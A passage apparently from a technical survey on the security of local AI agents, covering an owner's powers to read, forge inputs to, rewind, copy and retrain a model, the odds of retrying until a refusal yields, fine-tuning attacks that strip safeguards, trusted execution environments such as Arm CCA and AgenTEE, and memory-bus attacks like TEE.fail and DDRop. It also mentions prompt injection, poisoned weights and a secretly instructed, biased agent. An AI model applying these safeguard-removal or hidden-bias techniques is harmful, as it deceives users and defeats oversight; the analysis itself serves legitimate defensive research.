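The owner can meet these requirements by keeping the latest digest somewhere the laptop cannot change. If the phone stores digest 500 and the laptop later produces only 490 entries, the owner knows that some are missing. If the phone also stores the entries, the owner can recover any that were deleted. Write-once storage, such as a recordable disc, also protects existing entries, but it fills up, and the owner has to notice if new entries stop arriving.

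Neither method ensures that an entry is true when it is written. A hijacked agent can record false entries, so a program outside the agent, such as the network proxy or the payment program, should write the log. An attacker with root can still falsify new entries, but cannot change those already on the phone.

### When isolation hides the agent

Strong isolation can hide information the owner needs. Companies often install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When some of these companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor the agent's actions. The virtual machine that confined Cowork also kept the security software out, so the whole agent appeared as a single hypervisor process.

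Anthropic responded by letting administrators export Cowork's event logs, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards does not replace live monitoring. An owner can regain some visibility by recording what crosses the virtual machine's boundary, such as network requests and changes to shared folders. These records do not show which program inside the machine made a request, or why.

### What a second device can do for the owner

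The owner's phone can confirm a payment, check the laptop's start-up code and keep a copy of the log. A remote party could do all three, but the phone can do the last two over a cable, without an internet connection and without sending the owner's data to a company.

The phone has to be separate from the laptop in practice. If the laptop can control the phone, or if the agent can read and answer its messages, a hijacked agent may be able to approve its own requests. In 2008, Parno doubted that smartphones were simple enough to trust. A hardware wallet runs less software, but its small screen is better for checking a payment than a long contract.

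The provider gains little from these measures because the owner controls both devices and can approve anything the provider would want to prevent, enrol an altered system as the expected one, or delete both copies of the log.

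## What full control of the machine lets an owner do to an agent

An owner with root can read and change everything a local agent uses to choose its next word, unless special hardware shields part of the memory. A model's answer depends on its weights, its input and some random numbers, and the owner of an ordinary laptop controls all three.

### One step of local inference

Suppose the all-local mail assistant is deciding how to answer a message about a flight. It goes through five steps:

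1. The runtime loads the weights from the disk into memory. If the provider encrypted the file, the program has to decrypt it first.
2. The runtime joins the provider's instructions, the stored memory, the date and the latest tool results into one text.
3. The model processes the text and keeps intermediate results in an attention cache, so that it does not have to process the same text again for every new word.
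4. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the runtime uses a random number to pick one. This repeats until the reply is complete.
5. The runtime reads the reply and runs any tool it requests.

Root can reach the data at every step.

| Data | What the owner learns by reading it | What the owner can do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model | Alter the model's behaviour in every later session |
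| System prompt | The provider's unpublished instructions | Delete a rule or add one |
| Attention cache | Parts of the text the model has processed, including instructions | Steer the model while the visible text stays the same |
| Tool results | Mail, fares and anything else the tools return | Make the model act on false facts |
| Clock | The time the agent goes by | Keep an expired permission in use |
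| Random seed | The numbers behind each choice of word | Repeat a step exactly, or draw a different answer |
| Output | The reply and any reasoning before it | Turn a refusal into a tool request |

The attention cache is easy to overlook because it contains numbers and no readable text. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that reading it may let someone reconstruct the system prompt, and that changing it may let them bypass a policy.

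Very small changes to the weights can also change a model's output. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one of Apple's models on a virtual iPhone. The model decides whether to group events or show the most recent one, and the edit reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs. The researchers saw no check of the weights when the model ran. However, the weight file was only 208 bytes long. In a large model, the main difficulty is finding the few weights that control a behaviour, according to *SoK*.

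### Reading, forging, rewinding, copying and retraining

The owner's powers over an unprotected agent fall into five groups. Each also has legitimate uses, which the owner would lose if the provider could block that power entirely.

| Power | What a hostile owner could do to the mail assistant | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Take the booking service's token and the provider's instructions | Check what the agent does with private mail |
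| Forging | Show it a false date, fare or message from the provider | Test how it reacts to a malicious email |
| Rewinding | Restore it to the moment before it refused a request | Recover from a hijacking |
| Copying | Run a hundred copies at once, or sell the model | Keep a backup |
| Retraining | Remove a refusal from the model | Teach it the owner's writing style |

The table leaves aside whether copying or rewinding could matter to the agent itself.

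An owner can forge a reply by changing "I can't help with that" to "Here is the letter", but this doesn't produce the letter. To get work that the model refuses to do, the owner has to deceive the model, ask again until it agrees, or retrain it.

### Why the agent cannot detect a forgery

Suppose the mail assistant has permission to spend money until the end of June, and in July the owner wants it to keep spending. The assistant can check the laptop's clock, but the owner can set it back. It can ask a website for the time, but the answer arrives through network software that the owner controls. If the website signs its answer, a program on the laptop checks the signature and passes the result to the model as text, and the owner can change that text too.

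The problem does not depend on how clever the model is. If the forged input is identical to what the model would have received in a genuine situation, the model has nothing with which to tell the two apart:

if input(forged) = input(genuine), then P(reply | forged) = P(reply | genuine)

Hiding a secret test inside the model does not help, because the owner can read the weights and watch the test run.

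Forgeries are often imperfect. The owner might set the clock to June but leave an email from July in the inbox, and a capable model might notice. But the owner can read the model's objection, restore the agent to an earlier state in which it has no memory of the mismatch, and remove the email.

The owner can make the assistant on the laptop treat a receipt as signed by a bank, but cannot forge a signature that the bank, or anyone else outside the laptop, would accept.

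### Asking again until the agent agrees

An owner who keeps asking benefits from the same arithmetic as an attacker who keeps sending injections. If the agent yields with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Chance of yielding on each try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
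|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each try takes ten seconds on a laptop, 1,000 tries take under three hours. About 3,000 tries, enough for a 95% chance of at least one success at p = 0.1%, take a little over eight hours. Rewinding keeps each try short because the owner can restart just before the refusal instead of repeating the whole task. It also keeps the agent from growing suspicious, since each restored copy has no record of earlier tries.

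The formula overstates the owner's chances when tries are not independent. A model may refuse one wording every time, and a runtime that always picks the most likely word will tend to repeat the same refusal. The owner can then change the wording. The owner also has to recognise a success, which is easy for a letter but harder for an answer the owner cannot check.

A provider that hosts the model can make retrying much harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a provider can verify its customers' identities, monitor for misuse and enforce its usage policies. Suppose it closes an account after 20 refused requests of the same kind. At p = 0.1%, one account then gives the owner about a 2% chance of success, and 1,000 tries require 50 accounts. A rate limit without bans only delays the owner. At 100 tries a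 day, 1,000 tries take ten days.

A local runtime could also stop after 20 refusals. But unless it stores the refusal count in hardware that the owner cannot rewind, the owner could reset that count as easily as the count of free fare searches.

Hosting also lets a provider correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had released that model's weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people running it choose to install it.

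### Retraining a refusal away

Retraining can remove a refusal permanently, so the owner need not overcome it for each request. Retraining can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier project that spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta.

Researchers have tried to train models to resist this. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates retraining attacks while the developer is still training the model and rewards the model for keeping its safeguards. But Qi and colleagues later found that changes as small as a different random seed could overturn the conclusions of the original evaluation. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test the defences,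 the best hold for only several hundred training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full and convincing answer). After the most effective form of tampering, every model scored above 0.74 while losing at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. The model defended with TAR scored 0.12 lower on harmful requests than the same model without it. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

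All 21 models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a laptop. In a separate, smaller test, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was at least as easy to alter as the 8-billion version. Retraining on harmless data also weakened refusals, so an owner teaching the mail assistant a writing style may accidentally remove some of its safeguards.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four models against an attacker who trains for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest training setting, the defended models ended with scores of 0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

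One defence, VAA, kept the score below 0.07 on one model, Zephyr, but the defended model was much less capable than the original from the start. Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the defence would survive a longer attack. They attribute the general weakness of defences to the fact that the developer has to finalise the defence before release, and the owner can then choose how long to train.

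Many owners would not need to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because they could download a copy that someone else has already altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The largest open-weight models are harder to alter than those small enough for a laptop because, as Tse and colleagues point out, running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill.

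### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to share knowledge still has it, so developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training.

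The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the model's input. An agent with web search can fetch such information itself, and an owner can paste it in. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Even 10,000 retraining steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

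Later work has tried to make the missing knowledge slower to restore. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) concentrates unwanted knowledge in a part of the weights that the developer then deletes. The resulting model resists retraining about as well as one trained on strictly filtered data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In its largest model, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after training.

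In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with regular training steps that make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and measured how much medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone |
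|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20× |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The developers trained the largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, but an owner could reverse the effect with about 0.01% as much text. These numbers are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a larger model, a different subject and a different test of recovery.

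Filtering would do little to protect the mail assistant's refusal to write fraudulent mail. Casper and colleagues conclude from current research that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a simple tendency such as refusing harmful requests. A model that can write a persuasive business letter already has most of the skill needed to write a fraudulent one.

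### How often apps protect their models

A provider that does not publish its weights may still ship them inside an app. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tested, using simple methods that an attacker could use on their own phone. Apps often share models, so 18 extracted models affected 347 apps.

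Encrypting the models on disk did not protect them, because an app has to decrypt its model before running it and the owner can read the app's memory. The researchers found decrypted models in memory even when some developers had encrypted them several times. Microsoft warns of the same risk in current AI systems on customers' premises, where a privileged host may be able to read or change decrypted weights.

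Later results vary with the method and the choice of apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a tool that automatically extracted models from apps and got 82.73% of them to run. But *THEMIS* (2025) tried an earlier extraction method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of them, partly because developers had written their own decryption code. *SoK* also describes extraction as difficult when developers use custom encryption. Custom encryption slows an attacker down, but the device must still hold the decrypted model in memory.

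An unusual file format is also a weak barrier. Agyemang and colleagues converted 155 of Apple's models from a compiled format with no public decompiler into versions that ordinary tools can load and run. These are in addition to the 368 model files with readable parameters.

Most models in these studies do one job, such as recognising a face or filtering spam, so the percentages may not apply to the language models inside local agents. If an agent uses an open-weight model, the owner does not need to extract anything.

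### When the model stays on the provider's servers

Keeping the model remote takes away some of the owner's powers and weakens others.

| Power | What the owner loses | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The weights, the attention cache and any instructions the provider adds on its server | Everything the runtime sends or receives, and the tokens on the disk |
| Forging | Control of the weights and the random numbers | False tool results, dates and memories, and changes to a reply before the tools act on it |
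| Rewinding | Unlimited tries in private | Restoring the local memory and asking again, where the provider can see it |
| Copying | The model | The runtime, its local instructions and its memory |
| Retraining | Direct changes to the model | Any retraining service the provider offers |

Users can remove a closed model's protections through a retraining service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who did this, though the provider could still monitor the service and shut it down.

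The provider also has to enforce its limits on the server. In *LM-Scout* (2025), a study of Android apps that use language models, researchers got unrestricted access to the models behind 11 apps by injecting their own code into the apps. The servers behind two other apps still answered requests after the apps had disappeared from Google's store. The researchers skipped apps whose defences were difficult to bypass, so these cases do not show how common the weakness is. The mail assistant has the same weakness if its runtime, rather than the provider's server, limits the number of fare searches or filters out forbidden requests.

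Even a well-guarded server controls only the requests that reach it. If the remote model refuses to write a fraudulent email, the owner can have the runtime send that one request to an altered open-weight model on the laptop, then return to the remote model for the rest of the work.

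## Trusted execution on the owner's own device

Root can read a local agent's memory because the operating system controls which programs can read which parts of memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that takes this control away from the operating system. The owner can still start and stop the protected program, but cannot read or change its memory through software, even as root. The operating system and its administrator are therefore no longer part of the program's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly to protect the program.

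### How a TEE keeps root out

*Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) combines a memory ownership table, memory encryption and a small monitor program. CCA divides a device's software into four "worlds", and the hardware limits which memory each world can reach.

| World | What runs there | Memory it can reach |
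|---|---|---|
| Normal | The ordinary operating system and applications | Normal |
| Secure | The manufacturer's security programs | Secure and normal |
| Realm | Protected virtual machines, which Arm calls realms | Realm and normal |
| Root (unrelated to the root account) | Firmware | All |

Suppose the mail assistant runs in a realm, and the owner uses root to start a program that reads the assistant's memory:

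1. The program asks the kernel for access to the memory. The owner controls the kernel, so it agrees.
2. When the program tries to read, the hardware looks up that block of memory, typically 4 kilobytes, in the ownership table.
3. The block belongs to the realm world and the request comes from the normal world, so the hardware stops the read.
4. The owner cannot edit the table, because only the firmware can change it.

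The processor encrypts data when writing it to the external memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. Each realm can have its own key, while all software in the normal world has to share one.

The operating system and its hypervisor still decide how much memory and processor time each realm gets. They send these decisions as requests to the Realm Management Monitor, which checks each one before carrying it out. When a realm shuts down, the monitor erases the realm's memory before returning it to the operating system.

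### Fixed-purpose environments and confidential virtual machines

TrustZone, Arm's older TEE, provides the secure world, and the manufacturer usually decides in advance which programs run there. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, these are mostly small services, such as login checks and copy protection for video, and TrustZone's limited memory makes it a poor fit for a complete agent. Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor that guards keys and biometric data. An app can use the Enclave to create a key and sign data with that key, but cannot load a program into the Enclave.

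A confidential virtual machine protects an entire guest system, including its kernel, so an existing agent can run inside it with few changes. Intel's SGX lies between the two approaches and protects a selected part of one program, called an enclave. The limitations in the table come mainly from *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents.

| TEE | What it isolates | Main limitation for an agent |
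|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | A fixed set of programs | Little memory, and the manufacturer chooses the software |
| Secure Enclave | Apple's own security functions | Apps cannot run code in it |
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Limited memory, and moving in and out of the enclave takes time |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | New, and known mainly from research prototypes |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Little separation between components inside the machine |
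| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Separate encryption keys prevent machines from sharing protected memory |

A malicious hypervisor cannot read a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it might put back an old copy of the data or move blocks around. AMD added integrity checks in SEV-SNP to prevent both.

### AgenTEE's separate realms

AgenTEE, built by Abdollahi and colleagues, uses CCA to protect an agent whose parts come from different companies. The mail assistant would need one realm for its runtime, one for its model and one for the booking service's app. A single realm would keep the owner out but could let the maker of the runtime copy another company's weights.

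Setting up the assistant would take five steps:

1. The laptop starts each realm from a publicly available image that contains no secrets.
2. Each realm opens an encrypted connection to the company responsible for it and sends an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has started.
3. The company checks the statement and sends its secrets, such as the weights, the instructions or private runtime code.
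4. The realms check each other's attestations and set up regions of shared memory that the operating system cannot read.
5. An ordinary application outside the realms passes the owner's requests to the runtime and shows the replies.

The shared memory comes from an earlier design called CAEC. Without shared memory, realms would have to encrypt each message and pass it through ordinary memory. Forough and colleagues report that CAEC needs up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than that method. Two realms can also share one copy of a model, which reduced total memory use by 16.6 to 28.3%.

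### Who trusts whom in AgenTEE

The companies that supply the model, the runtime and the apps do not trust each other or the laptop's operating system, but they all trust the CCA hardware and its firmware. The user is assumed to trust the whole device, including the operating system that carries requests and replies. Malware with root could therefore read the user's requests and alter the replies, though it could not read the model's weights.

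Abdollahi and colleagues designed AgenTEE to withstand a malicious owner who has root on the device and attacks through software. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, such as opening the case, and side channels, which reveal secrets through things like timing and patterns of memory use.

CCA also reduces how much code the companies have to trust. A conventional virtual machine depends on a hypervisor, which Abdollahi and colleagues put at about 300,000 lines. CCA removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base and relies on a monitor of about 27,000 lines. But the prototype's realms run Linux, and a flaw in that copy of Linux could expose a company's secrets even if the monitor has no faults.

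### What AgenTEE costs in speed

No processor with CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues published in April 2026, so they ran OpenCCA, an open-source prototype of the architecture, on an inexpensive single-board computer, the Radxa Rock 5B. They measured speed and did not attack the system, so the experiment does not test how well CCA hardware would keep an owner out.

They compared AgenTEE with two weaker arrangements, in which the runtime and the model ran as ordinary processes or in ordinary virtual machines. The table shows the median time in seconds for nine typical requests.

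| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Extra time over processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.9% |

The last column is calculated from the times. For the final row, Abdollahi and colleagues give 4.08%, which does not match their measurements but does not affect their conclusion that the overhead stays below 5.15%. Roughly half or more of the extra time comes from using virtual machines, and the rest from CCA's protection.

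AgenTEE's overhead is a small percentage of a long running time. Even without protection, the chatbot with the Llama model took more than four and a half minutes to answer, because the board is slow and the model ran without a graphics processor. If some of AgenTEE's overhead is fixed, that part would take up a larger share of the running time on faster hardware. Forough and colleagues cite a 22% overhead from another study of on-device models under CCA, so 5% is not a safe general estimate.

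### Phones and PCs on sale in late 2026

An outside developer who wants to shield an agent on an ordinary consumer device has few options.

| Device | Closest available protection | Can an outside developer run an agent in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Protected virtual machines, on phones that support them | Only for development, or if the app comes preinstalled |
| iPhone or Mac | Secure Enclave | No |
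| PC with a recent Intel Core processor | No SGX or TDX | No |
| PC with a consumer AMD Ryzen processor | No SEV-SNP | No |
| Workstation with a supported Intel Xeon W processor | TDX | Yes, if the rest of the system supports it |

Android's protected virtual machines come closest on a phone. Google (2023) describes them as isolated, unlike ordinary virtual machines, which Android processes with the right privileges can access. But third-party apps cannot use them, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API*. In Android 15, any preinstalled app can get the necessary permission. A developer can also grant it to another app with a command from a connected computer, but only for development.

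Kuhne and colleagues do not count Android's protected virtual machines as a TEE. Android's hypervisor separates the virtual machines by controlling which memory addresses each one can use, so one mistake in the hypervisor could expose them all. Memory encryption is optional, and even when it is on, the protected virtual machines share a key with the rest of Android. If the hypervisor works correctly, it can still keep someone with root in Android out of the protected virtual machines.

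Google can use this protection for its own assistant on phones that other people own. *Android's Agentic Future*, from Google, lists the protected hypervisor among the technologies that safeguard data for features such as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on what the user is doing. To use it, an independent company would need a phone manufacturer to preinstall its agent.

Kuhne and colleagues propose moving Android's protected machines into CCA realms. Their design, Aster, would give each machine its own encryption key and start only machines that the manufacturer or vendor has approved. The approval rule would make it harder for malware to hide in a realm, but it would also let the manufacturer decide which shielded agents an owner could run. Kuhne and colleagues had no CCA processor either, and tested Aster on an emulator and an older Arm board.

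TEEs for whole virtual machines are found mainly in server processors rather than PC processors. AMD lists SEV-SNP for its EPYC server line, and Intel lists TDX for Xeon processors, including the Xeon W line for workstations. Windows 11 lets third-party developers isolate part of a program in a VBS enclave, but Microsoft's hypervisor enforces that isolation, so it has a weakness similar to Android's.

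AMD has even withdrawn a simpler protection, TSME, from its consumer processors. TSME encrypts a computer's entire memory, which helps against a thief who tries to read the memory chips but not against someone with root access. According to The Next Web, AMD said in 2026 that TSME applies only to its PRO processors, although an AMD engineer had written in 2020 that a consumer Ryzen chip should support it.

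### Why Intel removed SGX from consumer processors

Intel once offered outside developers a TEE, SGX, on ordinary PCs. It dropped SGX from its Core processors with the 11th generation but kept it on Xeon. In *Rising to the Challenge* (Rao), an Intel vice president explains that the company shifted its PC plans towards security features designed for PC makers and how people use PCs.

PC Gamer's *Intel 11th and 12th Gen chips can't play 4K blu-rays* points to two reasons for Intel's decision to drop SGX from consumer chips: repeated vulnerabilities and the extra work of writing software for one company's processors. Vulnerabilities alone do not explain the decision, since Intel continued to develop SGX for servers. Server customers had more use for it because they rent computers from companies they may not fully trust.

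One of SGX's few widely known uses on PCs was to stop people from copying the films they played. According to Intel, SGX handled the copy protection on 4K Blu-ray discs, and computers with newer Core processors cannot play those discs because the processors lack SGX. A provider that ties its agent to a TEE similarly risks having the agent stop working on the owner's next computer.

### Graphics processors

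Most local models run much faster on a graphics processor or another AI accelerator, but a TEE on the main processor does not automatically protect data sent to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. The accelerator can have its own TEE and decrypt the data internally, or the system can attach the accelerator to the main processor's TEE.

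Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip has its own TEE, which reduced throughput by 4 to 8% in tests cited by Forough and colleagues. The chip still needs a TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP on the main processor, and Forough and colleagues consider it a poor fit for devices outside data centres. Intel's TDX Connect, which links a confidential virtual machine to devices such as graphics processors, is available on many Xeon 6 processors, according to AnandP's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a future extension of CCA to bring accelerators into realms.

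Until consumer devices have such hardware, a provider could keep only the most sensitive parts of a model in a TEE and run the rest on an unprotected graphics processor, but this is risky. Such systems often reuse precomputed secret values to save time, and Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that exploits this reuse. The attack recovered the weights of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

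### The wall also hides the agent

A TEE separates the agent from the rest of the laptop, but the hardware may enforce that separation in only one direction. In standard CCA, the ownership table stops the normal world from reading realm memory but lets the realm world reach normal memory, so the monitor has to keep each realm within its limits. Aster adds a second ownership table so that the hardware protects each side from the other. This table applies while realm software runs and blocks access to all normal memory that Android has not chosen to share.

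Isolation that protects the owner and the agent from each other also keeps the owner from seeing what the agent is doing. When a virtual machine hid Claude Cowork from companies' security software, someone with control of the host could still have examined the virtual machine's memory. A TEE prevents anyone from examining its memory through the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a TEE also disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging features, because an attacker could use them to learn secrets or change what the program does.

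When an assistant runs in one of Android's protected virtual machines, the owner can inspect it only by giving up its protection. A developer can mark a virtual machine as debuggable, which gives access to its logs but makes it insecure. According to the Android Open Source Project, that setting helps determine the virtual machine's secret key. If the owner turned on debugging to see why the mail assistant had sent a strange message, the assistant would get a different key and could no longer open its protected storage.

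AgenTEE also limits what the owner can see of the agent's actions. If the assistant sends a booking to the airline app in another realm, the request travels through shared memory that the laptop cannot read. The app can then forward it over an encrypted connection. The owner's software may detect that the app contacted the airline's server, but not whether the app sent travel dates or a copy of the owner's mail.

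The owner can still stop a realm or cut its network connection, but these powers are too blunt for everyday supervision.

### A misled agent still has its permissions

A TEE protects a program's memory, but prompt injection arrives through the program's normal inputs. If the hijacked mail assistant from earlier examples ran in a realm, the hidden instructions in the plumber's invoice would still reach its model, and the realm would protect the resulting request to send €5,000 just as it would protect a legitimate request.

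Forough and colleagues make the same point about agents with badly chosen goals. Attestation can confirm which model and code are running, but not that the model behaves well. If someone poisoned the weights before the TEE measured them, the poisoned model would pass the check. Microsoft likewise warns that protected memory does not limit what a manipulated model can do through interfaces it is allowed to use.

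A shielded agent therefore needs the same restrictions as any other agent, and they matter more because the owner cannot look inside it to find out what happened.

### Open code inside, a policy check outside

The provider can reduce the conflict by hiding only the data that has to be secret, namely the weights, instructions and access tokens. It publishes the code that runs in the TEE, outside experts examine it, and attestation shows the owner that the laptop is running that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting people who supply private data audit where it goes, so that they can confirm the program does not save or copy it elsewhere.

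Google takes some of these steps. It reports that key parts of its AI security architecture for Android are open-source and "binary transparent", meaning people can check the released program against a public record. Outside experts have also audited them.

AgenTEE's public image can receive private runtime code after attestation, so an owner who has examined the image does not know everything that will run. Before owners could rely on this approach, the image would have to accept only data, such as weights and instructions, after attestation. But data can also change an agent's behaviour. For example, a secret instruction could tell the model to include the owner's contacts in every booking request.

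The owner therefore also needs a check on the agent's actions, such as the fixed rules outside the model that Microsoft recommends. A program called a mediator applies these rules. It permits only listed actions, restricts their details and frequency, and supplies a password or key only for an approved action.

The mail assistant would need two mediators, one for each side. The owner would want to run the first outside the TEE, where its rules and records are visible, and have it control access to mail, files and the network. The owner could copy the booking service's token if it were kept there, so the token needs a second mediator, which runs published code inside the TEE and limits fare searches without revealing the token.

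The first mediator works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Android's protected machines suit this because a machine can accept connections from the app that started it but cannot open connections to other Android processes. That app can therefore mediate the agent's requests to Android. In AgenTEE, the owner would have to prevent the realms from contacting outside servers directly after setup, and make the booking app send its requests through the mediator in a form the mediator can read.

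Even then, the owner can judge only what the agent does, not why. Suppose the assistant has secret instructions to favour an airline that pays the provider. Each flight recommendation is a permitted answer, so neither mediator would block it. The owner could discover the bias only by comparing the recommendations with fares from another source.

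## What physical access does to trusted hardware

A TEE keeps an owner with root access from reading a protected agent's memory through software. But the owner can also open the case, and much of what the agent depends on is outside the chip the TEE protects.

### The parts outside the chip

The processor enforces a TEE's protections, but the working memory is on separate chips, and data travels between the two over a bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. The disk and power supply are also outside the processor.

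Someone with physical access to a machine can attach equipment to its memory bus or power supply. Listening on the memory bus reveals encrypted data and the addresses it goes to. Interfering with the bus changes what the processor later reads. A very short dip in the supply voltage can make the processor skip an instruction, such as one that switches on a protection.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that attacks on the memory bus are harder to carry out in guarded data centres, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. A laptop's owner can do that at any time.

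### TEE.fail and recognisable ciphertext

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) described an attack using an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker observe the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang's team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand supplies, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs root access to control when the protected program runs.

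The interposer sees only encrypted data. But Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the result depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice, so an observer who cannot decrypt the data can still tell that it was repeated.

That was enough to steal a signing key. A signing program uses its key a few bits at a time, and each group of bits determines which entry the program fetches from a table. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like in encrypted form, then recovered the key by seeing which entries the program fetched while making a single signature.

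The stolen key authenticated the attestations of an Intel machine that had all of Intel's security updates. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations for any software on any computer, without using a TEE. If the mail assistant's provider sent its weights to every machine that produced a valid Intel attestation, an impostor could get them too.

AMD's newest server chips have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in its encrypted form. The feature does not protect the wires between the processor and memory, and the researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

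### DDRop and the missing freshness check

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that also interferes with it, making the memory module discard chosen writes without alerting the processor. The parts cost $159, excluding labour and development, and the team has published the designs.

The attack works because these processors do not check whether the data they read from memory is the latest version. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the writer from adding a new line, the old line remains and still makes sense when the writer unlocks the notebook.

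Suppose a protected mail assistant keeps its count of remaining fare searches in memory. It uses the last search and writes "0" over "1". If the interposer drops that write, the assistant next reads the old "1", which is still correctly encrypted. The owner gets the same result as restoring an old memory folder, but inside the TEE.

Besides resetting a counter, the researchers used dropped writes to tamper with tables of memory addresses on Intel's TDX. Trusted firmware fills each new table with blank entries. By dropping those writes, the researchers left their own planted data in the table, which gave a virtual machine they controlled access to memory anywhere in the computer. They could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original settings. They also made one of their own virtual machines produce a valid attestation for software it was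 not running.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team read a victim's memory and switched on debug mode only under TDX's default setting. The forged attestation also works under the stronger, optional setting.

An attacker needs only a few minutes with the machine to install the interposer. The rest of the attack runs in software.

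### Mior needs no interposer

*Mior* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, is an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that does not touch the memory wires. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card.

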